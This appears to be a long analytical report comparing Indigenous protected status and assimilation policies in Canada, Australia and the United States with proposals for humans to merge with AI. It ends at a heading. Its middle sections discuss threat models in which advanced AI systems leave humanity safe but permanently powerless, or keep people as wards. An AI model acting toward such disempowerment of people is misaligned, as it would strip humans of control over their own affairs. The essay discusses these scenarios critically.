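# Assimilation as a way out of protected status, and merging with AI as its modern counterpart

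## Protected status and the offer of a way out

Protected status meant that a colonial government kept an Indigenous people apart under special laws. These laws shielded the people's land from settlers but denied its members ordinary rights and any real power. Canada, Australia and the United States all governed Indigenous peoples in roughly this way during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. All three also offered individuals a way to leave protected status and gain the rights of the dominant group. Those who took it usually had to give up membership of their own people. Governments expected that if enough individuals did so, the people itself would dissolve into the surrounding society, which this report calls assimilation.

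A similar offer has appeared in discussions of artificial intelligence. Some technologists expect AI systems to outmatch humans at nearly everything, and fear that humans will then end up safe, comfortable and powerless. They propose merging as a way out, which means joining human minds to AI so closely that the two work as one system. Merging could begin with a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that lets a computer read signals from the brain or send signals into it. It could end in uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. Whether merging would preserve humanity or erase it, as assimilation policy aimed to erase peoples, depends on how the older ways out worked and how closely merging resembles them.

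### Life under protection

Protection in Canada began as something close to an alliance. In the Royal Proclamation of 1763, the British Crown declared that certain Indian nations lived under its protection and reserved lands for their exclusive use. Only the Crown could buy those lands, and only at a public assembly of the nation concerned. Britain needed these nations as military and trading partners. That need faded once Britain's colonies were at peace with the United States, according to *The Indian Act*, part of the 1996 report of the Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, a Canadian public inquiry. Settlers arrived in great numbers, game disappeared, and many bands came to rely on treaty payments. These nations had lost their relevance, meaning that they no longer had abilities or powers that others needed, so others no longer had to take their interests into account.

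Canada passed its first Indian Act in 1876 ("Indian" is the statute's word for members of what are now called First Nations). That year the department in charge described Indians as "wards or children of the State". A ward is someone, typically a child, whose affairs are managed by a guardian. David Laird, the minister who introduced the bill, told Parliament that Indians must be treated either "as minors or as white men".

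In practice, wardship affected most of daily life. People on reserves could not manage their own land or money. A federal official called the Indian agent supervised each reserve. From the 1880s he had a magistrate's powers, so he could have someone prosecuted and then try the case himself. Farmers on prairie reserves needed official permission to sell their crops. Agents there also required people to carry a written pass to leave the reserve, although no statute authorised this and the police feared that a court would find it illegal. From 1927, anyone who raised money for an Indian legal claim needed a licence from the minister responsible for Indian affairs. A 1933 directive required all complaints to Ottawa to go through the local agent, including complaints about him. Most people living on reserves could not vote in federal elections until 1960.

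The same Act contained protections that people valued. Outsiders needed a licence to live on reserve land, governments could not tax property there, and creditors could not seize it. George Manuel, a former president of the National Indian Brotherhood, called the Act "the one legal protection of our lands", and added that people had to give something up for it. In 1969 the federal government proposed to repeal the Act and end Indian status altogether, in the name of equality. Protest across the country forced it to withdraw the plan. Harold Cardinal, a young Cree leader, thought the Act discriminatory from start to finish, yet wrote that his people would rather go on living under it "than surrender our sacred rights".

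Australian governments built a comparable and in some respects harsher system. By 1911 the Northern Territory and every state except Tasmania had a protection Act, according to a Senate committee's account in the Parliament of Australia's *Life under the protection acts* (2004). Officials could order Aboriginal people onto reserves and decide whether they might leave, marry or take a job. In some jurisdictions the Chief Protector replaced parents as the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child. The local "protectors" were usually police officers. In 1901 Queensland set a minimum wage that, for most Aboriginal workers under permit, was less than an eighth of what white workers earned. Protectors could collect these wages and give workers back only pocket money. One witness remembered needing a permit to go fishing at Cherbourg, a Queensland reserve, and risking a weekend in jail for returning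 from town five or ten minutes late.

### Why governments offered exits

In 1844, a commission under the governor general Sir Charles Bagot gave an influential reason for offering Indians a way out of protection. The commissioners argued that protection was itself an obstacle to citizenship. It sheltered Indians from property tax and from losing land to creditors, but it also kept them from voting, since only landowners could vote. The commissioners also thought a separate Indian department bred dependency. On this view, protection caused the condition it was supposed to relieve, and the remedy was to move people out of protection gradually.

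One motive was money, because the Colonial Office in London had begun to question the expense of maintaining allies it no longer needed. The Bagot commissioners wanted a census and official lists of band members, so that only those listed could draw treaty payments. They also proposed to make whole classes of people ineligible, including Indian women who married non-Indian men, which would leave the Crown with fewer claims to pay.

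Land was another reason to offer a way out. Canada's main exit was enfranchisement, the loss of Indian status in exchange for full citizenship, which meant more than the right to vote. Crey, in *Enfranchisement*, traces the policy to an assumption that people would willingly surrender their legal and ancestral identities for this "privilege". An enfranchised man could take a plot of reserve land with him, and it would eventually lose its protection. Settlers wanted such land, and Frank Oliver, the interior minister, told the House of Commons in 1906 that in a conflict between Indians and whites "the interests of the whites will have to be provided for".

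The talk of uplift gave cover to these interests, but it was also partly sincere. Missionaries and humanitarian societies saw desperate poverty and believed that absorption was the only way to save Indian people from destruction. Some nations welcomed part of the programme. The Mississauga of the Credit River wrote to the lieutenant governor of Upper Canada in 1827 to thank him for his support, and hoped to "become a people...like our neighbours the white people". They were asking to prosper as a people, but officials either took this as a request to stop being one or came to act as though they had.

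By the twentieth century, officials had mixed motives for enfranchisement. The Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, in its *Conclusions*, quotes Duncan Campbell Scott, the senior civil servant for Indian affairs, who in 1920 asked a parliamentary committee for power to enfranchise people without their consent. Scott saw no reason for Canada to go on protecting people who were "able to stand alone", which sounds like respect and also like a wish to save money. He then said the bill's object was to continue "until there is not a single Indian in Canada" outside the body politic. Indigenous Foundations' *The Indian Act* reproduces a similar statement from 1887, in which John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, said the legislation aimed to "do away with the tribal system". Officials thus offered enfranchisement to individuals as a benefit and openly valued it as a means of ending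 the group.

In Australia, an exemption certificate released an Aboriginal person from the protection laws, but it came with conditions and could usually be revoked. In the United States, a Native American found competent could hold land without federal guardianship, and so could sell it and be taxed on it.

### Humans kept safe without power

The AI scenario that resembles protected status begins with humans losing relevance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought, which gives whoever governs them a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work more cheaply, the second reason disappears, and the first weakens with it. A government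 funded by taxes on AI profits has little need to heed its citizens, and states funded by oil revenue already show some of this pattern. This can happen without any AI system plotting against people, because firms and governments that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that do not.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, shelter and other necessities. In relative disempowerment, they may be richer than ever, but their share of influence over what happens shrinks towards nothing. Their cultural example of relative disempowerment is Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose arts and connections between tribes are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

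*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes something nearer to a reserve. It argues that very advanced AIs would have no use for humans, and therefore no motive to exploit them as farmers exploit animals or conquerors exploited the conquered. Keeping humanity alive and comfortable would take very little of the AIs' resources, so even a slight concern for human welfare, perhaps picked up from training on human writing, might be enough to make them do it. Humans would permanently have whatever quality of life modest resources allow, but would never get the resources to grow into the AIs' equals.

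One commenter under the essay doubted that such protection would be secure, citing humanity's record with indigenous peoples and extinct species. A guardian has to want the ward's survival enough to make sacrifices for it. Canadian history gives the objection some force. Settlers could harm Indian people without exploiting them, because they wanted the land, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. The essay replies that preserving humans would take a far smaller share of a superintelligence's resources than the acts of preservation at which humans have failed would have taken of theirs. That may be right, but human survival would still depend on the guardian's goodwill.

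The whole scenario is also open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for commonly assuming that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while firms and states still needed people, humans would stay relevant and have nothing to escape from.

Merging appeals to those who do expect the scenario because it promises influence as well as safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls it "probably our best-case scenario" in his essay *The Merge*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gives a motive that fits the comparison even better. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he wants people to keep a meaningful influence on the world rather than live in it like household pets. BCIs would be the first step.

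### The argument from the comparison

Several writers have drawn parts of the comparison, but none states the full argument. Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous cultures to illustrate what a marginal humanity might look like, and the LessWrong commenter uses Indigenous peoples as a warning about guardians. Jones (2025), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, likened people's absorption into digital technology to absorption into a dominant culture, and added that those absorbed often kept "spaces of resistance" in poetry, language and ritual. The argument that follows combines these parts with the history of the exits.

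1. Historical exits gave individuals rights on condition that they left their group.
2. Exits of this kind tend to end the group, whatever each person gains.
3. Merging and uploading offer relevance on a similar condition.
4. The survival of a group matters even where every one of its members survives.

So a general exit by merging would repeat the erasure at which assimilation policy aimed.

The sections on enfranchisement in Canada and on exemption and competency test premise 1 and supply much of the evidence for premise 2. The section on whether assimilation ends a people when its members survive covers premises 2 and 4. The sections on brain-computer interfaces and on uploading test premise 3. The section on what would survive of a person and of humanity returns to premise 4, because humanity may not be a group in the sense that the Cree or the Mississauga are. Someone could accept all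 four premises and still reply that people may leave a group if they choose, so another section discusses whether such a choice can be free.

Premises 1 and 4 look vulnerable. The condition in premise 1 was explicit in Canadian law, under which a person gave up a status and a place in a band. No statute would declare a merged person no longer human. If there is a condition, it lies in the change itself, and a modest BCI might not impose one. Premise 4 depends on what counts as the group. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines the future of humanity as whatever minds and developments originate from present human civilisation, with or without biological humans among them. On that definition, a fully merged population could still be humanity, in which case there would be no erasure to regret.

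The conclusion is about effects, whatever anyone's motives. Scott wanted Indians to disappear as a people, whereas Altman and Buterin want humans to last. The conclusion also concerns a *general* exit, since a group survives a few departures, at least if those who stay can keep their land and institutions.

The comparison has an important limit: colonised peoples were human beings whom governments wrongly treated as lesser, whereas the AI case supposes a real gap in ability. In *False Assumptions and a Failed Relationship*, the Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples lists four false beliefs behind Canadian policy: that Aboriginal people were inherently inferior and unable to govern themselves; that treaties were conveniences that governments could ignore; that wardship suited Aboriginal peoples, so others could act for their benefit without their consent; and that only non-Aboriginal values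 could define development.

Protected status helped produce the incapacity that officials used to justify it. In the 1880s white farmers on the prairies complained of competition from Indian farmers. Under the permit system an agent could stop an Indian farmer from selling produce or buying equipment. The Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples quotes the daughter of a Cree leader, who said that farmers left without income could not work their land, and that white neighbours who saw them idle concluded that Indians were lazy.

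The gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence would be real, not manufactured. The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all predict such systems within five years, according to The Nation (2026). Colonised peoples' situation could always have been remedied without anyone leaving the group, by lifting the restrictions and restoring self-rule (a group's power to decide its own affairs, including who belongs to it). Self-rule might not be enough for an outmatched humanity, so merging is a more reasonable thing to want than enfranchisement was. But the last two beliefs on the commission's list, about consent and whose values define development, are not claims about ability, so even a guardian who really was more capable would have to justify acting on them.

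## Enfranchisement in Canada: rights in return for Indian status

Enfranchisement began in 1857, when the Province of Canada, which covered the southern parts of today's Ontario and Quebec, passed the Gradual Civilization Act. Its preamble stated the aim of "the gradual removal of all legal distinctions" between Indians and other subjects of the Crown. To that end, the Act defined who was legally an Indian and offered individual men a way to give up that status.

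### How a man applied

An applicant had to be at least twenty-one. He went before three commissioners: the official who supervised his tribe, its missionary, and a person the governor chose. They had to find that he could speak, read and write English or French well, had a basic education, owed no money and was of good moral character. Many settlers would not have met these requirements. A man under forty who spoke one of the languages but could not read it could instead serve three years of probation, after which the commissioners reported on his conduct.

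If they approved, the governor announced the enfranchisement in the official gazette. The man received a lump sum for his share of the band's annuities and up to fifty acres of its reserve. He held the land for life, and his children could then inherit it outright. In exchange, he gave up any further claim on the band's land and money. His wife and children lost their legal status as Indians along with him, though nobody examined them or asked for their agreement.

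The Canadian Encyclopedia notes that an enfranchised man was still subject to the colony's general restrictions on who could vote. It reports that only one person, Elias Hill, a Mohawk from the Six Nations of the Grand River, ever enfranchised voluntarily under the Act. The usual estimate is that about 250 people were enfranchised between 1857 and 1920, when Canada had roughly 100,000 status Indians.

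Voluntary enfranchisement could not dissolve a people when so few applied for it. Officials could see this, and over the following decades Parliament changed the law so that enfranchisement depended less and less on anyone applying.

### Losing status without asking to

In 1869, two years after Confederation, the federal Parliament passed a second enfranchisement law. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Gradual Enfranchisement Act* sets out its terms. An enfranchised man had to declare the name and surname he would use. He kept his share of the annuities but otherwise lost his Indian status, as did his wife and unmarried minor children. A man who falsely declared himself enfranchised could go to prison for up to three months.

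The provision with the largest effect took status from women who had no wish to give it up. A First Nations woman who married a man without Indian status, even an Indigenous man, lost her own status, and their children had none. A man with status who married a woman without it kept his, and under the 1876 Indian Act his wife gained status through him. Whether such a marriage enlarged or shrank a band therefore depended on whether the husband or the wife belonged to it. Crey notes that women could also lose status because their Indian husbands had died or abandoned them.

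The 1876 Act combined the two earlier laws and allowed unmarried women to apply. Applicants needed the band's consent and an allotment of land from it, and then had to complete at least three years of probation. Parliament removed the safeguard of band consent in 1884. The 1876 Act also enfranchised anyone who earned a university degree or became a lawyer or a minister of religion, whether or not they wanted it. In 1880 Parliament limited this to people who petitioned for it. Until then, a band could not have a lawyer who was legally one of its members.

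In 1920, amendments that Duncan Campbell Scott had sought allowed compulsory enfranchisement on a larger scale. The department could appoint a board to report on whether an Indian was fit for enfranchisement, and the cabinet could then order it without an application. "I want to get rid of the Indian problem," Scott told the parliamentary committee. He soon tried to use the power against Fred Loft, a Mohawk war veteran who was organising a national league of Indians. The supposed privilege would have punished Loft by making him an outsider to the people he was trying to represent.

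Parliament repealed the compulsory power in 1922, after a change of government, and brought it back in modified form in 1933. Crey dates compulsory enfranchisement from 1876 to 1961, which covers both the early rule for graduates and the later powers. She also lists military service and long absences from the reserve, for example for work, among the reasons people lost status. The rule on marrying out lasted longer. Jeannette Corbiere Lavell, an Anishinaabe woman who had lost her status by marriage, challenged it and lost in the Supreme Court of Canada in 1973. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, took a similar complaint to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which found in 1981 that Canada had denied her the right to enjoy her culture in community with her own people.

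No single count covers everyone who left or lost status, but registrations after later reforms give some idea of the scale. Pamela Palmater, a Mi'kmaw lawyer, told a parliamentary committee that 130,000 people were registered after the 1985 reform, 38,000 after one in 2010 and 88,000 so far after one in 2017, figures that a member read into the record of the House of Commons (2026). These totals are a poor measure of how many people the old rules removed, because they include descendants who never had status to lose and cover several kinds of discrimination. Even so, they are hundreds of times larger than the 250 or so people who enfranchised in the first six decades. Most of the loss of status that officials had hoped to achieve through voluntary enfranchisement came instead from the automatic rules, above all the one on marriage.

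### Why bands opposed it and some people accepted

Bands saw at once that the 1857 Act threatened them, and one leader said it would "break them to pieces". Every successful applicant would take a piece of the reserve and a share of the band's money out of common ownership. A few departures would do little harm, but the losses would add up, and a reserve with private plots scattered through it would be hard to govern or defend. The Act also let outsiders decide who belonged to a nation, which nations had always decided for themselves. Councils petitioned for repeal, and some families took their children out of school in protest. Many of the same communities had welcomed schools and farming, as the Mississauga of the Credit River had in 1827, but they objected to giving up Indian status in return for rights.

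Individuals still had reasons to accept enfranchisement. Mandy Gull-Masty, Canada's minister of Indigenous services, described the offer to the House of Commons in February 2026 as a chance to vote, own property, practise law or become a doctor. According to the law firm JFK Law, some people also received land or money after showing that they were "fit" to enter Canadian society. Someone who already lived and worked in a city might reasonably have felt that status brought little except restrictions.

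Other people gave up their status to protect their children. CFJC Today's *B.C. court gives parliament 10-month deadline to make Indian Act comply with Charter* covers the case of Sharon Nicholas, whose grandfather gave up his status in 1944 to keep his children out of residential schools. These were boarding schools, mostly run by churches, that separated Indigenous children from their families and languages. The government was offering relief from a burden it had imposed itself, because the 1920 amendments that brought in compulsory enfranchisement had also given the department power to force Indian children to attend school.

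The plaintiffs in a class action filed in August 2025 argue that it is "misleading" to call such departures voluntary. According to the Canadian Press (2025), they say that parents often applied under duress to spare their children from the schools, and that a man's application included his wife and children. iNFOnews, a British Columbia news site, puts the number of people covered by the suit at between 5,000 and 10,000. A later section discusses whether a choice made under that kind of pressure can count as free, but the wives and children made no choice.

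### The same rights without giving up status

Canada never needed to make people choose between status and citizenship, as its electoral law showed more than once. In 1885 Macdonald's government gave the federal vote to Indian men in the eastern provinces who met a property test, and they kept their status. Wilfrid Laurier's government took that vote away in 1898 for partisan reasons, not because the combination had proved unworkable.

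In 1960 Parliament extended the federal vote to all adults with Indian status without requiring them to give anything up. The old argument for making them give up status first was that people who paid no tax on reserve property, and did not own it individually, had no claim to a vote. Parliament left the tax exemption and the reserves as they were. Gull-Masty told the House that before 1960 a First Nations woman like her could have sat there only by renouncing her status, a bargain she called "participation in exchange for erasure".

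Enfranchisement remained law for another twenty-five years, although it no longer offered the right to vote. The belief that equality required ending separate status also persisted, and in 1969 it shaped the government's failed plan to abolish Indian status for everyone.

This history supports the first premise of the argument from the comparison, because Canadian statutes explicitly made rights conditional on leaving the group. It also shows that the condition was a policy, since the government controlled both the rights and the status and could have separated them at any time, as it did in 1960. Merging with AI would be different if the technology itself imposed the condition, because no legislature could then remove it.

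### How descendants inherited the loss

The equality guarantee in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms took effect in April 1985, and Parliament revised the Indian Act to comply with it. The reform, Bill C-31, abolished enfranchisement and ended the rule on marrying out. It restored status to women who had lost it by marriage and to people who had enfranchised. It also let bands adopt their own membership rules, so their membership lists could now differ from the federal Indian Register, the list of people with status.

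Bill C-31 also created two grades of status, named after subsections 6(1) and 6(2) of the Act. According to Barriston Law's *When Enfranchisement Outlives the Law*, a person registered under 6(1) can pass status to a child whoever the other parent is, but someone registered under 6(2) can generally do so only if the other parent is also entitled to registration.

| One parent | Other parent | Child |
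|---|---|---|
| 6(1) | 6(1) or 6(2) | 6(1) |
| 6(2) | 6(2) | 6(1) |
| 6(1) | no status | 6(2) |
| 6(2) | no status | no status |

Suppose Ruth, who is registered under 6(1), has a son with a man who has no status. The son is registered under 6(2). He has a daughter, Clara, with a woman who has no status, and Clara has none either. This is the second-generation cut-off, under which a child has no status after two successive generations of parenting with people who have none. If Clara's mother had been registered, Clara would have come under 6(1) and the two-generation count would have started again.

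The rule applies even if Clara grew up on the reserve in Ruth's house, speaking Ruth's language. Registration is a federal classification and, as Barriston Law stresses, differs from Indigenous identity and from citizenship in a First Nation. But it has practical consequences. *Proposed changes to second generation cut-off are in Liberals' hands* (Bulowski, 2026) quotes Grace Blake, a Gwichya Gwich'in delegate to an assembly of Dene communities in northern Canada, who warned that children without status may miss out on health coverage and money for schooling, and may be excluded from the treaty and from their band's membership list.

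The cut-off is relevant to the second premise, that exits of this kind tend to end the group. As long as people have children with partners from outside, which is hard to avoid in a small community, the number of people entitled to registration will tend to fall without any official persuading or compelling anyone. Gull-Masty, whose government has resisted the quickest way of ending the rule, agrees that the rule is eroding entitlement from one generation to the next.

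Families in which someone had enfranchised were even worse off. For example, suppose two brothers, Peter and James, both have status. Peter enfranchises in 1944 and James does not. Both marry women without Indian ancestry a few years later, and each has a son in 1950. James's wife gains status by marriage under the law of the time, so his son has two registered parents. Peter's wife gains no status because Peter has none. In 1985 the law restores Peter's status, or treats him as having it if he has died, but does not give his wife status. Each son marries a woman without status after 1985 and has a daughter in 1990.

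| | James's family | Peter's family before the Nicholas decision |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6(1) | 6(1), restored in 1985 |
| Son, born 1950 | 6(1) | 6(2) |
| Granddaughter, born 1990 | 6(2) | no status |

The two granddaughters have the same degree of First Nations ancestry, but only one has status. The other lacks it because of an application Peter made forty-six years before she was born.

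Families have spent years trying to undo enfranchisements. Thomas and Scott MacIntyre asked the Federal Court (2015) to revoke a July 1922 cabinet order that had enfranchised their grandmother, Elsie Russ. Women who had married out and regained their status in 1985 faced a similar problem. Sharon McIvor of the Lower Nicola Band went to court, and vLex's *McIvor v. Indian Affairs* records the complaint that a man was at a disadvantage in passing on status only because his entitled parent was his mother. The British Columbia Court of Appeal agreed in 2009 that part of the 1985 scheme was discriminatory, and a reform followed in 2010. Another court case led to the reform of 2017. Neither reform gave full equality to the descendants of people who had enfranchised on application.

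### Nicholas v. Canada

Sharon Nicholas and fifteen others brought that claim in June 2021. Each had a parent, grandparent or great-grandparent who had applied for enfranchisement. According to Barriston Law, the two sides paused the case in January 2022 so that the government could change the law. The government introduced a bill that December, but the plaintiffs lost patience and resumed the case in May 2024. The bill died when Parliament dissolved in early 2025. By then the government had conceded that the rules breached the Charter and that it could not justify them.

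In a judgment on 19 August 2025, Justice Fitzpatrick of the Supreme Court of British Columbia took the view that the rules treated descendants of enfranchised people as "less Indian" than others with the same ancestry. Enfranchisement, in which a person gave up Indian status to gain citizenship, was still affecting people who had never made that exchange. She struck down the paragraph that put people who had enfranchised on application in a less favourable category, along with some wording in another paragraph. In the example above, Peter's son would move up to 6(1) and his granddaughter would gain status under 6(2), like her cousin.

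The main dispute was over when the ruling should take effect. The government wanted a delay so that Parliament could pass a national solution. Fitzpatrick thought its warnings of administrative chaos were somewhat exaggerated, but she accepted that a ruling in one province could produce a "confusing patchwork" of rules under a federal law. The department had already put 1,462 applications on hold. Fitzpatrick suspended the ruling until 30 April 2026 but gave the sixteen plaintiffs immediate relief.

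Parliament missed the date. CBC's *Federal government asks B.C. court for more time to make Indian Act changes* (2026) reports that the government requested six more months. The ruling in fact took effect on 13 June 2026, about six weeks late and only for people with a connection to British Columbia. Indigenous Services Canada's *Addressing inequities in registration due to individual enfranchisement (Nicholas decision)* gives four ways to show one, any of which is enough:

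- The applicant or a direct ancestor lives in the province, or the ancestor lived there at death.
- The applicant or a direct ancestor is entitled to affiliation with a First Nation there.
- The enfranchisement took place there.
- The person enfranchised came from a First Nation there.

So the rules now differ between provinces, the outcome the judge had tried to avoid. Peter's granddaughter can register if he belonged to a band in British Columbia. If he belonged to one in Ontario and no one in her direct line has a link to British Columbia, her application stays on hold.

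The ruling also leaves out people whose entire band had enfranchised, as the Michel Band in Alberta did in 1958. The Michel Band is the clearest Canadian example of a group losing its legal existence, along with its reserve, through enfranchisement, though its descendants have continued to organise as a community.

### Bill S-2

The government introduced Bill S-2 in the Senate on 29 May 2025 as the intended national solution. In its original form, the bill would give families with a history of enfranchisement the same entitlement as everyone else. Gull-Masty told the House that this would restore entitlement to about 3,500 people. The government had given the court a larger estimate of about 6,200 additional registrations over thirteen years. The bill would also help women whom the old law had moved to their husbands' bands rejoin the bands they were born into.

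The Senate of Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)* (2025) would require the department to remove anyone's name from the register at their request. They would remain entitled to registration, as would their children and later descendants. Removal would therefore affect only the person who asked for it, and that person could register again. The process involves no test of character and no transfer of land. Compared with the 1857 Act, this is close to a model of how to let individuals leave without using their departure against the group.

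The Senate then went much further than the government had intended. More than sixty witnesses told its committee that the bill did not go far enough and called for an end to the cut-off, according to Anishinabek Nation's *Update on Bill S-2* (2026). The senators agreed and, according to Indigenous Services Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)*, amended the bill so that one registered parent would be enough to pass on status indefinitely. Clara would then qualify through her father. This change would take effect twelve months after the bill became law. The senators also removed clauses that would have protected the government from claims for past losses. The Senate passed the amended bill on 4 December 2025.

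Gull-Masty says that the cut-off must end, but she opposes the change in this form. She argues that Ottawa has a duty to consult First Nations, that they have not agreed on a replacement, and that imposing one would repeat the old pattern of deciding for them. She also warned that a fight over the cut-off would delay help for the 3,500. *ISC Minister Pushing to curb Second-Generation Cut-Off Legislation* (Murray, 2026) reports that Gull-Masty said in July 2026 that she would push to introduce separate legislation by the end of the year.

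Supporters of the amended bill regard the consultation as a delaying tactic. Senator Paul Prosper, who proposed the amendments, cites the backing of some 500 First Nations in Passafiume (2026), *Senator, MP, advocate call on Ottawa to pass Indian Act status law*. Palmater told the House committee that Canada saves money as long as it keeps eligible people off the register. She estimated likely growth of 7,500 people a year across 630 First Nations, or about twelve each. Billy Morin, a Conservative member, asked why the government wanted more consultation on this bill when First Nations had complained of too little on others.

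The minister's argument has some force on band membership. Bands that control their own lists could keep applying their own rules, but for bands whose lists the department keeps, a wider register would directly add members and increase demand for housing and money. The argument is much weaker as a defence of the cut-off itself. Ottawa imposed that rule, and a First Nation that wants to define its own citizens more narrowly does not need the federal government to deny status to other nations' grandchildren. Amending the Act is compatible with giving First Nations full control over who belongs to them, and the Chiefs of Ontario support both.

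The amended bill reached a House of Commons committee in February 2026. On 22 October the committee's Liberal members voted against moving on to a detailed review of its clauses, while Conservative and Bloc Québécois members voted in favour. The vote left the bill in committee with no date for its return. This account of the vote comes from *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (2026), by the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs, which campaigns for the amended bill.

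## Exemption in Australia and competency in the United States

A man who enfranchised in Canada gave up a legal status and could take a piece of the reserve with him. The United States and Australia set different terms. American Indians whom officials found competent generally remained members of their tribes, but the federal government stopped protecting their land. Aboriginal people with exemption certificates escaped the protection laws, but had to live apart from relatives who were still subject to them. *Strategies of Elimination* (Ellinghaus, 2007) compares the two systems through the records of two boards, one that toured Oklahoma for five weeks in 1917 and one that sat in New South Wales through the 1940s and 1950s.

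### Allotment and the fee patent

Tribes in the United States held most reservation land in common until Congress passed the Dawes Act in 1887. The Act let the government divide a reservation into plots, called allotments, and assign them to individual members, usually 160 acres for the head of a household and less for others. The government could open the remaining "surplus" land to settlers. It held each allotment in trust for the first 25 years, during which the owner could use the land but could not sell or mortgage it, and local governments could not tax it. *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* (McDonnell, 1981) describes the trust period as protection for the owner while he learned to support himself. When the period ended, he received a fee patent, a deed of full ownership that also ended federal guardianship.

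Western congressmen pressed for Indian land to come onto the market sooner. The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior issue a fee patent early to anyone he considered competent. The patent made its holder a citizen and the land taxable and saleable. McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, quotes Francis Leupp, the commissioner of Indian affairs, who expected the law to free Indians from "the shackles of wardship". In the law's first two years, the Indian Office approved nearly every application. In 1908 it found that 60% of the people with patents had already lost their land.

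Officials never settled what competence meant. Leupp ranked business ability above education, ancestry and even morals, and once awarded a patent to a convicted murderer. He was puzzled that some agents recommended people because they wore short hair. The agent at Crow Creek in South Dakota thought the procedure defeated itself. He wrote in 1912 that an owner could make the same use of the land while it was in trust, so a request for the right to pay taxes on it was good evidence of incompetence.

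### The Cheyenne and Arapaho board

While the board that examined the Cheyenne and Arapaho was on its way to Oklahoma, a delegation from the two tribes was travelling to Washington to have it called off. One delegate told the assistant commissioner that if they took over their own affairs, "all of our property and money would fall into the hands of grafters". The board still went ahead with its interviews, which began on 19 January 1917.

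The board dealt with 786 cases in 36 days, including 84 in one day at the town of Cantonment. According to Ellinghaus, the minutes show that 11.2% of the people interviewed wanted a fee patent and 87.4% firmly said they did not. The board still declared about a tenth of those who refused to be competent. In total, it declared roughly 130 people competent, or 16.8% of those it saw. Based on these percentages, about half of them had said they did not want a patent.

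The historian Donald Berthrong counted 167 people whose land lost its restrictions, which would be about a fifth of those interviewed. Ellinghaus gives both his number and her own lower one without reconciling them.

Berthrong also noticed that many of the people chosen had no occupation and lived on rent from their allotments, so business ability cannot have been the real test. Three-quarters of his 167 were under forty. In Ellinghaus's tabulation, everyone found competent had some schooling, and about four in five spoke at least some English. White ancestry helped a great deal. Only 5.7% of the people interviewed had any on record, but they made up a quarter of those found competent, so roughly seven in ten of them were found competent, compared with about one in eight of the rest.

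Two months later the Indian Office turned this tendency into a rule. Commissioner Cato Sells declared everyone with less than half Indian ancestry competent, despite growing evidence that most people with fee patents soon lost their land.

### The last arrow

In 1916 Franklin Lane, the secretary of the interior, devised a ceremony for handing over the patents because he wanted recipients to feel the importance of the change. A man in traditional dress stepped out of a tepee and shot an arrow into the distance, and the presiding official told him, "You have shot your last arrow." The man returned to the tepee and came out in "civilized" clothes. He put his hands on a plough to show that he had chosen a white man's life of work, accepted a purse as a reminder to save, and repeated a pledge to the American flag. James McLaughlin, an official who led many of these ceremonies, had helped design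 them. According to ND Studies' *Section 9*, a page on North Dakota history, he argued against using a coup stick as the symbol because only Plains peoples had that tradition, while nearly every tribe had at some time used the bow.

Lane presided over the first ceremony, on the Yankton reservation in South Dakota. McDonnell relates that when Lane arrived, he found that many of the people about to receive patents had already agreed to sell their land. He spent hours investigating and withdrew 25 names. Then, in front of two thousand spectators and a film company, he handed patents to about two hundred others. McLaughlin was disappointed about the sales, but thought having to hustle for a living would make the sellers stronger.

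The ceremony presented competency as a passage out of Indian life and into white society. But Ellinghaus writes that most recipients stayed on the reservation and were worse off than before.

### Patents without consent

Commissions like the one in Oklahoma were the most visible part of the policy, but reservation superintendents issued far more patents, 13,545 between 1906 and the end of 1917 compared with the commissions' 1,824. By 1920 the total had passed 32,000 patents, covering 4.2 million acres. McMillen reports that the Indian Office forced about 10,000 of them on their owners.

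Lane ordered one commissioner to submit the names of competent people who had not applied for patents, and called them "the very ones we should be sure to get". At the Kiowa agency in Oklahoma, only twelve of the five hundred people interviewed signed an application. A commission gave a patent to Rush Roberts, president of the Pawnee Tribal Council, even though he had told it through an interpreter that he could not read, write or speak English and did not want one.

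McMillen describes how owners then lost their land. Taxes were due immediately, and few owners had the cash to pay them. An owner would mortgage the allotment to pay the tax, fall behind on the mortgage while new taxes accrued, and finally sell the land or lose it at a tax sale. In a 1928 statement signed with her thumbprint, a Kiowa woman named Tsomah said she had taken the patent only because she had to. She said she had sold the land to pay taxes and debts, and asked, "What else could I do?"

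Three Coeur d'Alene landowners in Idaho, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused from 1916 to accept their patents or pay the tax. Their protest led to *United States v. Benewah County*, in which a federal appeals court ruled in 1923 that the promise of tax-free land was a property right that the government could not remove without the owner's consent. The Indian Office interpreted the ruling narrowly. Charles Burke, the new commissioner, for whom the 1906 Act is named, held that anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land had waived the right, so Tsomah and most others in her position got nothing.

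These cases suggest a danger in merging that the Canadian history does not. A fee patent gave people the same legal freedom as their white neighbours, but not cash, credit or experience in a market full of people who wanted what they owned. Someone who linked their brain to an AI system and gave up the protections kept for ordinary humans might be similarly exposed. If they were still much less capable than the AIs they had to deal with, equal standing could lead them to lose whatever they had.

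### Certificates in New South Wales

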